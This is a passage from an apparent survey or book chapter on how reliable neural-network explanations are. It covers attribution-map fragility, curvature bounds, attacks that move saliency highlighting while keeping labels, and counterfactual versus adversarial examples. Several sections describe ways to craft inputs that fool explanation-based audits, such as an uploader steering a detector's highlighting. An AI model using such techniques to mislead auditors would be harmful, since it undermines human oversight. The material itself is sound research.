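Like Geirhos and colleagues' theorem on feature visualisation, this result concerns what can be guaranteed, and trained networks might behave better than the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They tested whether a feature's score could be used to tell if raising the feature would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data.

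On images, every method was close to guessing. The experiments changed one pixel at a time, whereas people look at whole regions, so this result is less relevant to how people use maps. The results for tables are more worrying, because each feature has a meaning and people do read the scores one by one. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on a measure of patient survival, a conclusion the scores alone can't justify.

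### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the question precisely and then running the network on inputs that answer it. Suppose we want to know whether the output changes by at least ε when a feature moves by up to δ, and the output can't change faster than L times the change in the feature. If we try n random values and report an effect whenever we see a change larger than ε, we never raise a false alarm, and the chance of catching a real effect is at least

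1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs give a 92% chance. If ten features may act together, a chance of over 90% requires about 20,000 runs, because the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

The number of runs needed also depends on L. If the output can change 100 times as steeply, a 90% chance takes about 575 runs instead of five for a single feature. Networks that react strongly to tiny changes are therefore the hardest to check this way. The approach works best for questions about a few features or one region.

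### Where people use the maps

Medical imaging is one of the main uses of highlighting. *Recent Advances in Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2023) covers relevance propagation. The tissue study mentioned above uses this method to colour pixels red where they support a diagnosis and blue where they count against it. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. The highest scores lay around the edges of lesions, which suggests that the network uses these edges.

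Maps have also exposed mistakes. In a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, integrated gradients showed that the word "charles" pushed the network towards "yes or no". In a network that predicts the activity of molecules, several atoms had identical scores although they were bonded to different neighbours. This led Sundararajan and colleagues to inspect the network's design, where they found that it failed to combine information about atoms and their bonds properly.

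Colin and colleagues' prediction test supports a similar use, because Grad-CAM maps helped people predict the outputs of the husky-or-wolf classifier but not those of the classifier for two species of fox. Maps seem most useful for showing which region of an image a network relies on, when somebody can then alter that region.

If a map highlights a hospital's watermark on an X-ray, that is a good reason to remove or replace the watermark on many X-rays and see whether the diagnoses change. This test is worth running even if the map doesn't highlight the watermark, because a score of zero doesn't prove that the network ignores it.

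## How a small change can move the highlighting but not the answer

An attribution map can change completely while the network's answer stays the same. A very small network is enough to show this. It outputs the larger of two inputs, which takes a single ReLU:

f(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b)

| Input (a, b) | Output | Gradient | Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | Shapley values from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
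| (1.00, 0.99) | 1.00 | (1, 0) | (1.00, 0) | (0.505, 0.495) |
| (0.99, 1.00) | 1.00 | (0, 1) | (0, 1.00) | (0.495, 0.505) |

At (1.00, 0.99), a slight increase in a raises the output and a slight change in b does nothing, so the gradient highlights only a. At (0.99, 1.00), it highlights only b. Each input has changed by one hundredth and the output hasn't changed, but the highlighting has moved from a to b. If a and b measured how clearly a photograph shows a cat's left and right ears, two photographs that look identical could have maps that highlight opposite ears.

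Integrated gradients has the same problem, because whichever input is larger at the end of the straight line from (0, 0) is larger all along it. Shapley values change far less because they average over both orders of adding the inputs, but their ranking still flips, so a reader who looks only at the top-scoring input would see the same jump.

A deep network has thousands of ReLUs, and a slight change to the picture can switch many of them on or off. Sarpong and Commey describe how the gradient is therefore constant within each of the network's linear regions but jumps at their borders, while the output changes continuously. A perturbation that crosses some of these borders can change the highlighting a lot and the output very little.

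### Curvature

In a smooth network the gradient turns gradually instead of jumping, and the rate at which it turns is the curvature of the network's function. If g is the gradient at a picture and H is the table of second derivatives (how fast each entry of g changes with each input value), a small perturbation δ has these effects:

change in output ≈ g · δ + ½ δ · Hδ

change in gradient ≈ Hδ

If a perturbation is at right angles to g, the first term of the output change is zero. The second term is usually tiny because it contains δ twice. Suppose such a perturbation has a length of 0.01 and the second derivative in its direction is 100. The gradient changes by about 1, but the output changes by only 0.005.

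For a plain weighted sum, H is zero, so no perturbation can move the highlighting. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, therefore look at the next simplest case, a curved function q applied to one weighted sum, S = q(w · x). If every pixel value shifts by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, each gradient score changes by the proportion

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) × q″ / q′

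where q′ and q″ are the first and second derivatives of q. This is the same sum that lets tiny changes add up to a wrong answer, and Ghorbani and colleagues conclude that maps of pictures with more pixels are easier to change. However, the proportion is the same for every pixel, so in this network the whole map gets brighter or darker and the highlighting stays where it was. To move the highlighting, a network has to combine several weighted sums, as the larger-of-two network combines b and a − b.

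In the simple case, unlike in deep networks, the perturbation that changes the gradient most is also the one that changes the output most. Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between these two directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and conclude that they can be at right angles. This is weak evidence that the networks are special, because almost any two unrelated directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions are nearly at right angles. But it is enough for an attacker, who only needs a direction that affects the map and leaves the answer mostly unchanged.

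### A limit on how far the map can turn

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) describe the same effect geometrically in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. If the network's output is pictured as the height of a hillside, inputs with the same output form a contour line, and the gradient at each point on the line points straight uphill, at right angles to it. Someone who walks along the line stays at the same height, but the uphill direction turns wherever the line bends. A one-metre walk turns that direction by about 0.6 degrees on a circular contour with a radius of 100 metres, and by about 57 degrees on one with a radius of one metre.

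For photographs, the contour is a surface in a space with one dimension per pixel value, and it can bend by different amounts in different directions. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that for two inputs p and q on the same surface,

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| × d(p, q)

Here n is the gradient scaled to a length of one, λ is the strongest curvature of the surface in that neighbourhood, and d is the length of the shortest path from p to q that stays on the surface. That path can be much longer than the straight line from p to q, just as two houses facing each other across a fjord may be 100 metres apart but a day's walk along the shore. So two nearly identical pictures can be far apart along the surface and have very different maps.

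The theorem assumes that the gradient doesn't shrink to zero nearby and that the network uses a smooth version of the ReLU called softplus:

softplus(x) = log(1 + exp(βx)) / β

Softplus resembles a ReLU more closely as β grows, and λ can be at most β times a constant that depends on the weights. If the larger-of-two network uses softplus with β = 1, its gradient is (0.5025, 0.4975) at (1.00, 0.99) and (0.4975, 0.5025) at (0.99, 1.00), a difference too small to notice on a map. With β = 1,000, the gradients at these points are almost exactly the (1, 0) and (0, 1) that a ReLU gives.

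For β = 1 the bound is 0.01, almost exactly the amount the scaled gradient changes. For β = 1,000 it is about 13, which is uninformative because two vectors of length one can never differ by more than 2. For a true ReLU, β is infinite and the theorem sets no limit. The theorem therefore guarantees a steady map when curvature is low, but doesn't show that a particular map is unsteady when curvature is high. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) gives a simpler version for functions that are roughly quadratic near the input, which doesn't require calculating distances along a surface. In this version, the relative change in the gradient is at most the length of the perturbation times a normalised measure of curvature.

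### Photographs with the wrong map

Ghorbani and colleagues showed that real maps can change this much. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier, labelled correctly, and made maps with the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method related to relevance propagation that compares activations with those for a reference picture. Then they changed the photographs by up to eight brightness steps per value, either at random or in directions chosen to disturb the map. The deliberate changes never altered the label and hardly affected the network's confidence.

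They compared maps by rank correlation and by how many of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. For all three methods, fewer than 30% stayed on average after random changes of eight steps. In a picture 224 pixels wide and high, two unrelated lists of 1,000 pixels would share about 2%. Deliberately chosen changes lowered both measures much further, though maps made with integrated gradients changed least.

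The figure for random changes understates how stable the maps look. Random changes rearranged small patches of highlighting but mostly kept its overall shape, so a person comparing the two maps would see the same object highlighted. Deliberately chosen changes could move the highlighting to a different object. In a photograph of a trailer truck, one such change moved it to a cloud above the truck, and the network still answered "trailer truck".

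The same methods were harder to disturb on CIFAR-10, whose pictures have far fewer pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues took this as support for their argument about the number of pixels, but the CIFAR-10 network also had a different design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of picture size.

Dombrowski and colleagues tried the harder task of giving one photograph the map of another. They tested six methods, including integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and relevance propagation, each on 100 randomly chosen pictures. A barely visible change gave a photograph of a dog the map of a cat. Another produced a map that spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". The classifier, VGG-16, kept its original label for every picture, and its output vector typically moved a distance of about 0.001.

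It is surprising to find guided backpropagation on that list, because its maps barely change when the network's weights are replaced with random numbers. A method's maps can apparently depend little on what the network has learned and still change a lot when the picture changes slightly. Passing one of these tests is therefore weak evidence that a method would pass the other.

Explanations that use no highlighting can change in the same way. An influence function estimates which training pictures contributed most to an answer. Ghorbani and colleagues tested one on a network that distinguishes roses from sunflowers. After deliberately chosen changes of eight brightness steps, on average only two of the five most influential training pictures stayed in the top five. For one sunflower picture, the explanation changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses, while the network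 became more confident that the picture showed a sunflower. Random changes of about ten steps had much less effect, with a rank correlation of 0.8 between the training pictures' influence before and after.

### Vision-language models and audio

These experiments used image classifiers that are now old, but *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) tested three versions of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions. The usual highlighting map for CLIP scores each patch of a picture by how closely the model's representation of that patch matches a text such as "bench", and doesn't use gradients. A small change to a picture moved the highlighting from a bench to the background, but CLIP still answered "bench".

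They measured the overlap between the top patches before and after with the Jaccard index, on which 1 means identical lists.

| Pictures | Jaccard index across three versions of CLIP |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| MS-COCO (everyday scenes) | 0.56 to 0.61 |
| Flickr30k (captioned photographs) | 0.73 to 0.87 |

The change in highlighting is smaller than it sounds. If the two lists are equally long, an index of 0.45 means that they share about 62% of their patches, and 0.87 means about 93%. When Babadi and Karimipour left out the main term meant to move the map, the index was 0.72, lower than the 0.79 for the complete attack. By their own measure, the attack without that term moved the highlighting more, although they describe it as moving the highlighting less.

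The predicted probabilities changed by at most 0.004, but this isn't good evidence that the model's output stayed put. In a comparison on two kinds of picture, ordinary attacks changed CLIP's answer outright while changing its probabilities by as little as 0.0014. The fact that CLIP kept its answer under the new attack is more convincing. (Babadi and Karimipour also summarise earlier work which found that somebody who alters a model can change its maps while leaving its answers much the same.)

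*The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* (Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski, 2026) studied three networks that detect computer-generated songs. Each network takes a recording as a picture, with time along one axis and pitch along the other, so Grad-CAM and relevance propagation can highlight the sounds that led to its classification. Brightness steps don't apply to sound, so the study kept the perturbations quiet enough that, by its estimate, the rest of the recording would hide them from a listener.

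They scored the damage to each of 100 recordings as

(1 − (C + T) / 2) × Q if the verdict stayed the same, and 0 otherwise

C is the similarity of the two maps, T is the overlap of their ten highest-scoring points or regions, and Q is the sound quality on a scale from 0 to 1. If C is 0.6, T is 0.2 and Q is 0.9, the score is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

Sound quality stayed high as measured by PESQ, an automatic score that runs from −0.5 to 4.5. The median was between 3.77 and 4.43 for the three networks, compared with about 2.8 for an attack that ignored audibility. No people listened to the recordings, so it is only a prediction that the changes are inaudible. Kitłowski and colleagues rank the networks by damage score but don't report the scores, so it is hard to tell how far the highlighting moved.

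The three networks differed widely in how easily they were disturbed. AST was the easiest, with a mean rank of 3.0, and SpecTTTra was the hardest, with 7.8. Both process sound with attention, while VGGish, which uses sliding filters, ranked between them at 4.2. This fits poorly with Kitłowski and colleagues' conclusion that attention-based networks are more vulnerable. They base it on a separate analysis, in which the maps of those networks shifted in a consistent direction. Among the recordings, dense rock and electronic music was the easiest to attack, probably because it can hide more noise, and sparse classical and acoustic pieces were the hardest.

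### JPEG compression and noisy microscopes

Most people who look at an attribution map don't face an attacker, but their pictures do go through file compression and imperfect cameras. Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, tested ten explanation methods on skin photographs, chest X-rays and retinal scans. They compared maps by structural similarity, a measure designed to follow human perception, on which 1 means identical. These are their results for Grad-CAM on skin photographs:

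| Change to the picture | ResNet50 accuracy | ResNet50 map similarity | ConvNeXt accuracy | ConvNeXt map similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 1 | 93% | 1 |
| Lower contrast | 90% | 0.92 | 93% | 0.60 |
| JPEG compression | 77% | 0.71 | 83% | 0.45 |
| Speckle noise | 73% | 0.68 | 75% | 0.38 |

JPEG compression changes the maps, but it also changes many answers. Grad-CAM explains one particular class, so its map should change when the network switches to another diagnosis. Lowering the contrast gives a clearer comparison because accuracy barely changed. ConvNeXt, a modern network of sliding filters, was just as accurate on low-contrast pictures, but its maps had a similarity of only 0.60 to its maps for the original pictures. ResNet50's maps hardly changed. The stability of a map seems to depend on the network at least as much as on the method.

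How much the highlighting appears to move also depends on the measure used. When Repetto and colleagues attacked the plain gradient map with changes of two brightness steps, the structural similarity for ResNet50 on skin photographs was only 0.29. A second measure, which first averages the scores over small neighbourhoods, gave 0.75 for the same maps. The attack had mostly shuffled scores between nearby pixels, which matters much less to someone who wants to know which part of a mole the network uses than to someone who reads single pixels.

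SmoothGrad had a similarity of 0.61 or 0.62 for ResNet50 on these photographs under all three ordinary changes and under attack. The similarity barely varied, which suggests that much of the difference between maps comes from the random noise that SmoothGrad itself adds to the picture. Comparing two SmoothGrad maps of the same unchanged picture would test this.

Kanamugire and Djoumessi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, report a more reassuring result for mild noise. They added noise and blur to microscope images of blood cells, which networks classified as healthy or infected with malaria. Under mild corruption, the rank correlation between the Grad-CAM maps before and after stayed above 0.90. The correlation fell as the corruption got worse. Blur did less harm than noise, which when severe moved the highlighting well away from its original region.

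As the maps became less stable, the networks' confidence fell, and it did so before their accuracy fell. A clinic could use a drop in confidence as a warning to check both the diagnosis and the map. This warning was absent in the attacks on ImageNet photographs, because the chosen changes left confidence almost unchanged.

Grad-CAM's correlation of 0.90 is compatible with the 30% overlap that Ghorbani and colleagues found after random changes. Grad-CAM produces a coarse map with at most a few hundred positions, while the overlap depends on exactly which 1,000 of some 50,000 pixels score highest. If the highest scores move to other pixels in the same region, the overlap falls but the coarse map barely changes.

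### Is the map wrong?

Both gradient maps of the larger-of-two network are correct, even though a small change in the inputs moves the highlighting from a to b. At (1.00, 0.99), raising a by 0.005 raises the output by 0.005, and raising b by the same amount does nothing, as the gradient (1, 0) implies. At (0.99, 1.00), the effects of a and b are swapped. The network's sensitivity to each input changes between the two points, so a map that was the same at both would be wrong for at least one of them.

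Ghorbani and colleagues say the same of their own results, because the perturbed input is a different input and the new map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at that input. *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty* (2024) relies on this reasoning to choose gradient maps over methods like LIME, on the grounds that gradient maps should reflect instability in the model rather than in the technique.

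The reply holds for the gradient but not for every explanation. Two runs of LIME on the same network and photograph can highlight different parts of the photograph, and in that case the method is at fault. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) found that methods that query the model on altered inputs were generally less stable than gradient methods.

CLIP chooses its answer by comparing the text with a single summary of the whole picture, whereas its map comes from comparing the text with each patch separately. If an attacker can change the patch scores without changing the answer, perhaps the answer never depended much on those scores. The map would then be a poor explanation even for the unaltered photograph. The experiments don't settle this, because they didn't test whether CLIP relied on the highlighted patches.

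Even a correct map may be useless to the person reading it. The gradient at (1.00, 0.99) implies that b doesn't matter, which is true as long as b rises by less than 0.01. If b rises by 0.02, the output rises by 0.01. The map doesn't show this limit, and in a photograph the limit may be smaller than one brightness step. Most readers think the highlighting is about the photograph they see, but many photographs that look the same to them have different maps.

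Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses a map to decide where to take a biopsy. If two scans of the same tumour look identical, but one map highlights the upper part of the lung and the other the lower part, the doctor can't use either to choose a site, however accurately each describes the network. The doctor wants to know about the tumour, but a gradient only describes how the network responds to small changes in pixel values.

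*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* argues that how robust an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Someone debugging a model wants to know exactly what influenced the output, including any noisy pixels that happened to matter. An explanation meant to help someone understand both the model and the thing it models should leave out such accidental influences, and may have to be more robust than the model itself.

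*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes a stability score that is 1 if small random noise never changes the explanation, and lower the more the explanation changes. A method that highlighted the centre of every picture, whatever the network computed, would score 1. For a network that outputs the larger of its two inputs, a gradient map would score badly near the point where the inputs are equal, although it is exactly right there. Stability is therefore useful only together with faithfulness to the network, and *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) lists the two as separate requirements.

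For Sarpong and Commey, the conflict is between faithfulness at one point and faithfulness averaged over a neighbourhood. If we average the gradient of the larger-of-two network over random inputs around (1.00, 0.99), with a typical spread of 0.1 in each input, we get about (0.53, 0.47). This is a fair description of the neighbourhood, where either input may be the larger, but it is wrong at the point itself, because a tiny change in b has no effect there. Smoothing methods are designed to give up some faithfulness at the point in exchange for faithfulness over the neighbourhood.

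The plain gradient is the right tool for an engineer who wants to know how an attacker could change this network's answer, and a jumpy map is a useful finding. Someone who wants to know whether a network generally relies on snow to recognise wolves needs a steadier description, preferably one that holds across many photographs, and coarse maps of ordinary pictures can still help with that. A doctor or a loan applicant who has only one input and one map is in the worst position. They could add a little random noise and see whether the highlighting moves. If it does, they shouldn't act on the map. Even if it stays still, a deliberately chosen change could move it much further than random noise of the same size.

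An auditor also has to consider that someone else may supply the input. Suppose a music service investigates an upload by using its detector to highlight the suspicious sounds. The uploader could have prepared the recording so that the detector still classifies it as computer-generated but highlights something harmless. The uploader could then use the highlighting to dispute the verdict. The highlighting would correctly describe the network's response to that recording, but the uploader would have chosen what it showed.

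## When the smallest change that alters an answer explains nothing

Someone refused a loan mostly wants to know what would have got it approved, and has little use for a list of scores. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving them a counterfactual explanation, which states the smallest change to the input that would have changed the answer. In their example, an applicant who earns £30,000 is told that the bank would have offered the loan at an income of £45,000.

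Wachter and colleagues want such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. They argue that none of these aims requires explaining the program's inner workings.

To find a counterfactual for a neural network, a computer leaves the weights alone and searches for a new input x′ that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, f(x′) is the network's output for the new input x′, y′ is the output the person wanted, and d measures the distance between the two inputs. The computer raises λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. The result is the closest input the search can find that produces the wanted output.

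Szegedy and colleagues' search for adversarial examples has the same two parts: the size of the change and a penalty for missing the chosen answer. Wachter and colleagues point out the match and call the smallest change that alters a picture's label "a counterfactual by a different name".

### One formula, two results

For a weighted sum S = w · x + b that gives "yes" above zero and "no" below it, nobody needs to search. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give the smallest change that brings the score to the threshold:

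r = −S w / ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Each input moves in proportion to its weight, since inputs with large weights raise the score most for the distance they travel.

Suppose a bank scores applicants on income and savings, both in units of £10,000, with weights of 3 and 4, and an applicant's score is 5 below the threshold. Then ‖w‖² = 9 + 16 = 25, and

r = (5 / 25) × (3, 4) = (0.6, 0.8)

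The applicant needs another £6,000 of income and £8,000 of savings, which add 1.8 and 3.2 to the score. This reads as advice.

Now take a colour picture with 150,528 values, weights that are all 0.01 in size, and a "cat" score that is also 5 below the threshold. The sum of the squared weights is about 15.05, so each value changes by

5 × 0.01 / 15.05 ≈ 0.0033

This is less than one brightness step (0.0039). The explanation is a list of 150,528 tiny adjustments, and someone comparing the two pictures sees no difference.

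The change to the picture is larger overall than the change to the loan application, with a length of about 1.3 compared with 1, but it is invisible because it is spread over so many values.

A deep network has no single list of weights, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use the gradient instead. They take the step the formula gives, recalculate the gradient, and repeat until the label changes. For GoogLeNet, the average change needed was about 0.2% of the length of the picture's pixel vector. That figure measures how easy the network is to fool, but it doesn't explain why the network chose the original label.

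### What separates advice from an attack

Wachter and colleagues partly blame the choice of distance measure. Research on adversarial examples mostly uses measures that favour small changes to many values. They recommend instead dividing the size of each change by how much that variable typically varies, then adding up the results, which favours changing only a few inputs. Without the scaling, the loan applicant would need £12,500 more in savings and no extra income, which is simpler advice.

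The same preference doesn't help much with the picture. Even if each value could move across the whole brightness range, at least 500 of them would have to change, and the result would be a scatter of coloured dots. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point to experiments in which changing a single pixel was usually enough to produce at least one other label. That pixel is easy to find, but it doesn't explain why the label changed.

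Browne and Swift think the difference lies in what the inputs mean. An applicant knows what income is, but few people would learn much from being told that a picture was classified as a building because of the redness of one pixel. They suggest stating counterfactuals in terms of hidden units instead. In their invented example, a network classifies a picture as a building because a unit that usually responds to hubcaps has an activation of 0.32, and would have classified it as a car if the activation had been 0.87.

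This requires units with reliable meanings, which Browne and Swift considered the exception. Even with a good hubcap unit, an imperceptible perturbation might raise the unit's activation to 0.87 without adding a hubcap to the picture.

Counterfactuals can be nonsensical even when the inputs are meaningful. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. They then searched for the smallest changes that would give each student an average prediction. When they used straight-line distance, the search changed race to values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they restricted race to 0 or 1, the search changed one student's earlier grade average from 2.7 to 8.4 and another's from 3.7 to −1.6. The grades returned to a normal range when the distance measure accounted for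 how much each variable varies.

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, instead distinguishes adversarial examples from counterfactuals by requiring only the former to be misclassified. A classifier that is right about every picture therefore has no adversarial examples, but it still has counterfactuals, such as a handwritten 3 altered until it really is a 9.

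He also denies that meaningful inputs make the difference, since people can attack systems that process ordinary forms. An applicant might get a loan by claiming two more pets than she has. And some counterfactual images inform people. In one set of handwritten digits, the lower-left stroke separated a 6 from a 5.

Freiesleben's account helps explain why searches on photographs mostly produce errors. Training pictures of different classes are far apart and make up a tiny share of all possible pictures. The nearest picture with another label is therefore likely to be one that training gave the network little guidance on.

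This definition works well for attacks but is less useful for deciding whether a counterfactual explains anything. Suppose a network mistakes a cat for a dog, and an invisible change corrects the answer to "cat". Freiesleben wouldn't count the altered picture as adversarial, because the new answer is right, but a person would learn nothing from it. If changing only a loan applicant's race turned a refusal into an approval, that would explain a good deal, whether or not the approval was correct. Browne and Swift add that a loan decision may have no independent right answer, because the bank's decision settles who gets the money.

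Another account is based on realism. Wachter and colleagues suggest that adversarial pictures lie slightly outside the "space of real-images", and that a counterfactual should describe a world that is possible as well as close. This would rule out both a grade average of 8.4 and the altered photograph. Browne and Swift find this account unsatisfying, because people have printed adversarial pictures, photographed them with poor cameras and still fooled networks. Freiesleben likewise thinks that many adversarial examples are realistic inputs that the network hasn't seen.

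In practice, methods for generating counterfactual explanations can be hard to tell apart from methods for generating adversarial examples. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identified conditions under which popular methods of each kind are equivalent, and derived limits on how far apart their solutions can be. A program meant to provide explanations may therefore produce something very close to an adversarial example.

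Browne and Swift seem to be right about what matters most to a reader, provided that "meaningful" describes the change rather than the inputs. People can interpret a 3 turning into a 9 even though they can't interpret single pixels. A useful counterfactual needs a change that people can recognise and that could really occur, but the new answer doesn't have to be correct.

### Realistic pictures from a second network

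Researchers usually get recognisable, realistic changes by using a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures. They add some noise to the photograph and let the generator remove it in small steps. At each step, the classifier's gradient pushes the picture towards the desired class. The result should look like a real photograph of nearly the same scene, perhaps with a different muzzle or ears.

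*Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023) applies this to eye scans. It uses the extra model because a classifier can't produce realistic counterfactuals by itself. Clinicians and AI experts judged how realistic the scans looked, but a scan could look realistic without showing what the classifier relies on.

A generator alone may not be enough. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) wanted a method that works for any ImageNet classifier. They also used an adversarially trained classifier to guide the process, so that it wouldn't settle on trivial changes that mean nothing to people. The resulting picture therefore depends on the generator and this second classifier as well as on the network being explained.

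*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) does without the adversarially trained classifier. It uses a highlighting method to choose the region to alter and discards part of the classifier's gradient. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) also confines the change to a region fixed in advance. Restricting the region makes it clear where the picture changed, but the generator still influences what appears there. If a highlighting method chooses the region, that method's mistakes also carry over to the counterfactual.

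*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) states the main objection to using a separate model to make the altered inputs realistic. The realism then comes from what that model has learned about the data, so the explanation may convince people without describing the network. Learned image priors cause the same problem in feature visualisation.

A small example shows how bad this can get. Describe each picture by two numbers, one for how clearly it shows pointed ears and one for the strength of a faint texture. One network answers "cat" when the ears reach 0.5 and ignores the texture. Another answers "cat" when the texture reaches 0.5 and ignores the ears. In the generator's training photographs the two always had equal values, so it produces only pictures in which they are equal. Starting from a picture with neither, the smallest changes are:

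| Network | Without the generator | With the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only the ears | Ears +0.5 | Ears +0.5, texture +0.5 |
| Reads only the texture | Texture +0.5 | Ears +0.5, texture +0.5 |

The generator produces the same counterfactual for both networks, and people see only that ears have appeared. They would conclude that both networks look for ears, which is wrong for one of them. To find out which, somebody could add ears to a photograph without adding the texture and run both networks on it.

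*Faithful Model Explanations* proposes counterfactuals "only as plausible as the model permits". It uses the network, instead of a separate model, to measure how typical an input is of the desired class. If the network has learned a strange representation of cats, the counterfactual should look strange too. This is the right aim for someone who wants to find a network's faults, but for an ordinary image classifier the picture may be hard to recognise, like unrestricted feature visualisations.

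Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, avoid the mismatch between classifier and generator by building them as one model. The classifier bases its decisions on a layer of concepts that people can name, and changes to those concepts guide the new picture. This is close to Rudin's advice to use readable models from the start, and it has the same limitation, which is that a hospital already using a different classifier would learn about the new model, not its own.

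### The dilemma

Ilyas and colleagues described a conflict that arises for any network that relies on patterns people can't see. An explanation has to leave those patterns out to be readable, so a complete explanation will contain something its readers can't recognise. Counterfactual pictures have this problem too, and the list of 150,528 adjustments is an example.

This applies to decision trees, feature visualisations and attribution maps as much as to counterfactuals. Some techniques make explanations look cleaner by building in assumptions about what an explanation should look like. Ilyas and colleagues argue that these techniques hide patterns that are useful to the network.

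People may have some ability to see the patterns. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, describes a study by Zhou and Firestone in which people picked the label they thought a computer had given to adversarial images. They did much better than chance. But many of the images were nonsense pictures with clearly visible patterns, so the result is weak evidence that people can see changes of less than one brightness step.

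### Lens flares and migraines

Buckner's own reply is that some of the patterns may be artefacts, whereas researchers tend to treat them either as noise or as real properties of the objects in the picture. Artefacts are regular patterns that arise when an instrument interacts with the world. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, is good evidence of where the light came from, but there was no bright disc in the scene.

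He gives the example of the visual migraines he had while living in Germany, which came only when he cycled through a particular forest in bright sunshine. The jagged shape they produced in his vision was therefore a perfect sign that he was in that forest, although it was not part of the forest.

An artefact can be useful once people know where it comes from. When engineers approximate a sudden jump in a signal by adding up smooth waves, the sum overshoots at the jump. Buckner points out that this could help someone timing the parts of a heartbeat, because the overshoot marks where the jump is. But someone who used the overshoot's height to set a pacemaker's voltage could make a serious mistake.

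Other patterns that people can't see may be real. Some birds have four kinds of colour receptor and see strong contrasts in feathers that look dull to most people. Buckner speculates that networks predict how proteins fold by using complex patterns spread along the whole molecule, which people might never grasp. He thinks science could still use such patterns, because precision, accuracy and a good fit with other theories can make up for an explanation being hard to understand.

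To tell artefacts from real patterns, Buckner suggests checking whether very different networks find the same pattern, and whether intervening on it changes anything else. The jagged shape fails the second check because medicine that stops the migraine doesn't change the forest. Agreement between networks is harder to interpret, because networks with similar designs may share an artefact, and Buckner admits that researchers don't yet know which design choices they would have to vary.

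His proposal helps a scientist decide whether to trust a pattern, but it doesn't remove the dilemma. If a network diagnoses tumours from an artefact of the scanner, a faithful explanation has to mention the artefact, even if it has nothing to do with tumours. The proposal does help make explanations readable. If researchers could explain how a fragile pattern arises and when it occurs, they could describe it in words even though nobody can see it. Similarly, people can't hear the frequency at which a passing train's horn really sounds, but they understand why the pitch seems to drop. Researchers don't yet have such a theory for most of these patterns.

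### When part of the explanation is enough

A simpler reply is that nobody needs a complete explanation. Browne and Swift cite Tim Miller's survey of how people explain things to each other, which found that people rarely if ever give the full cause of an event. The loan applicant can use the £45,000 figure without knowing the bank's other rules.

This is a good reply for many purposes, but it depends on what the explanation leaves out. Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual with all other variables held constant, which rarely happens in life. Freiesleben imagines an applicant who spends years raising her salary and is refused again because she is now too old or the bank has changed its program. The original explanation correctly described how the old program would respond to one altered form, but it didn't guarantee that a later application would succeed.

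Several counterfactuals may also be equally close but involve different changes. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend offering a varied set, so that an applicant who can't raise her income might learn that paying off a debt would also work.

Partial explanations are much better at showing that a network uses a feature than at showing that it doesn't. In the law-school example, once race could only be 0 or 1, the counterfactuals for black students always changed their race to white. This shows that the prediction depended on race, and a student could use it to challenge a decision without knowing any of the network's 941 weights. The same network's counterfactuals for white students did not change race, so a white student who read only his own explanation might have concluded that race played no part.

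Likewise, if adding ears alone to a photograph changes the answer to "cat", the network responds to ears in that photograph, whatever else it uses. But no collection of such findings can show that the network doesn't use faint textures, or that an invisible change won't switch its answer from "cat" to "ostrich". Choosing better things to display can't provide that assurance. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations which are both readable and faithful depend on how the network is trained, and that training has to build in human assumptions about which patterns should count.

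## Training and smoothing for steadier explanations

Retraining a network is expensive and changes its answers, so the easiest way to get a steadier attribution map is to leave the network alone and smooth the map. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, average maps over noisy copies of the picture:

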